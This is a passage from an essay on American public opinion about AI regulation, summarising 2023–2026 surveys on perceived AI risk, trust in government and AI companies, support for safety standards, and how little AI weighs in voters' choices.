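Fear is more closely linked to support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who thought AI was riskier were more likely to support slowing its development or banning some forms of it. People who trusted the government also supported regulation more, while those who trusted AI companies supported it less.

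If these links are causal, an executive's warning could increase support for regulation by making AI seem more dangerous, but could also reduce it by convincing listeners that such an honest company can be left to regulate itself. The second effect is probably small, because 74 percent of Americans express little or no trust. But a survey taken at one time can't show that the links are causal, since people who already like regulation may be more willing to describe AI as risky.

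Support for regulation was high well before September. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026 and found that 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. The result is more convincing because the question mentioned slower development, although Quinnipiac did not ask people to accept higher prices or a Chinese lead. In October, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that most voters wanted new rules and thought that neither Trump's administration nor Congress was taking AI's risks seriously enough (Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026)).

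Later that month, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all. But people don't necessarily vote on the opinions they give pollsters. In The Argument's poll, only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters left it off their list even though they thought it would probably cause human extinction. The poll preceded the attack on Hugging Face and the September warnings, so the 6 percent figure may have risen since. Many voters also had no obvious party to choose on the issue, since about four in ten Americans told AP-NORC that they trusted neither Democrats nor Republicans on AI.
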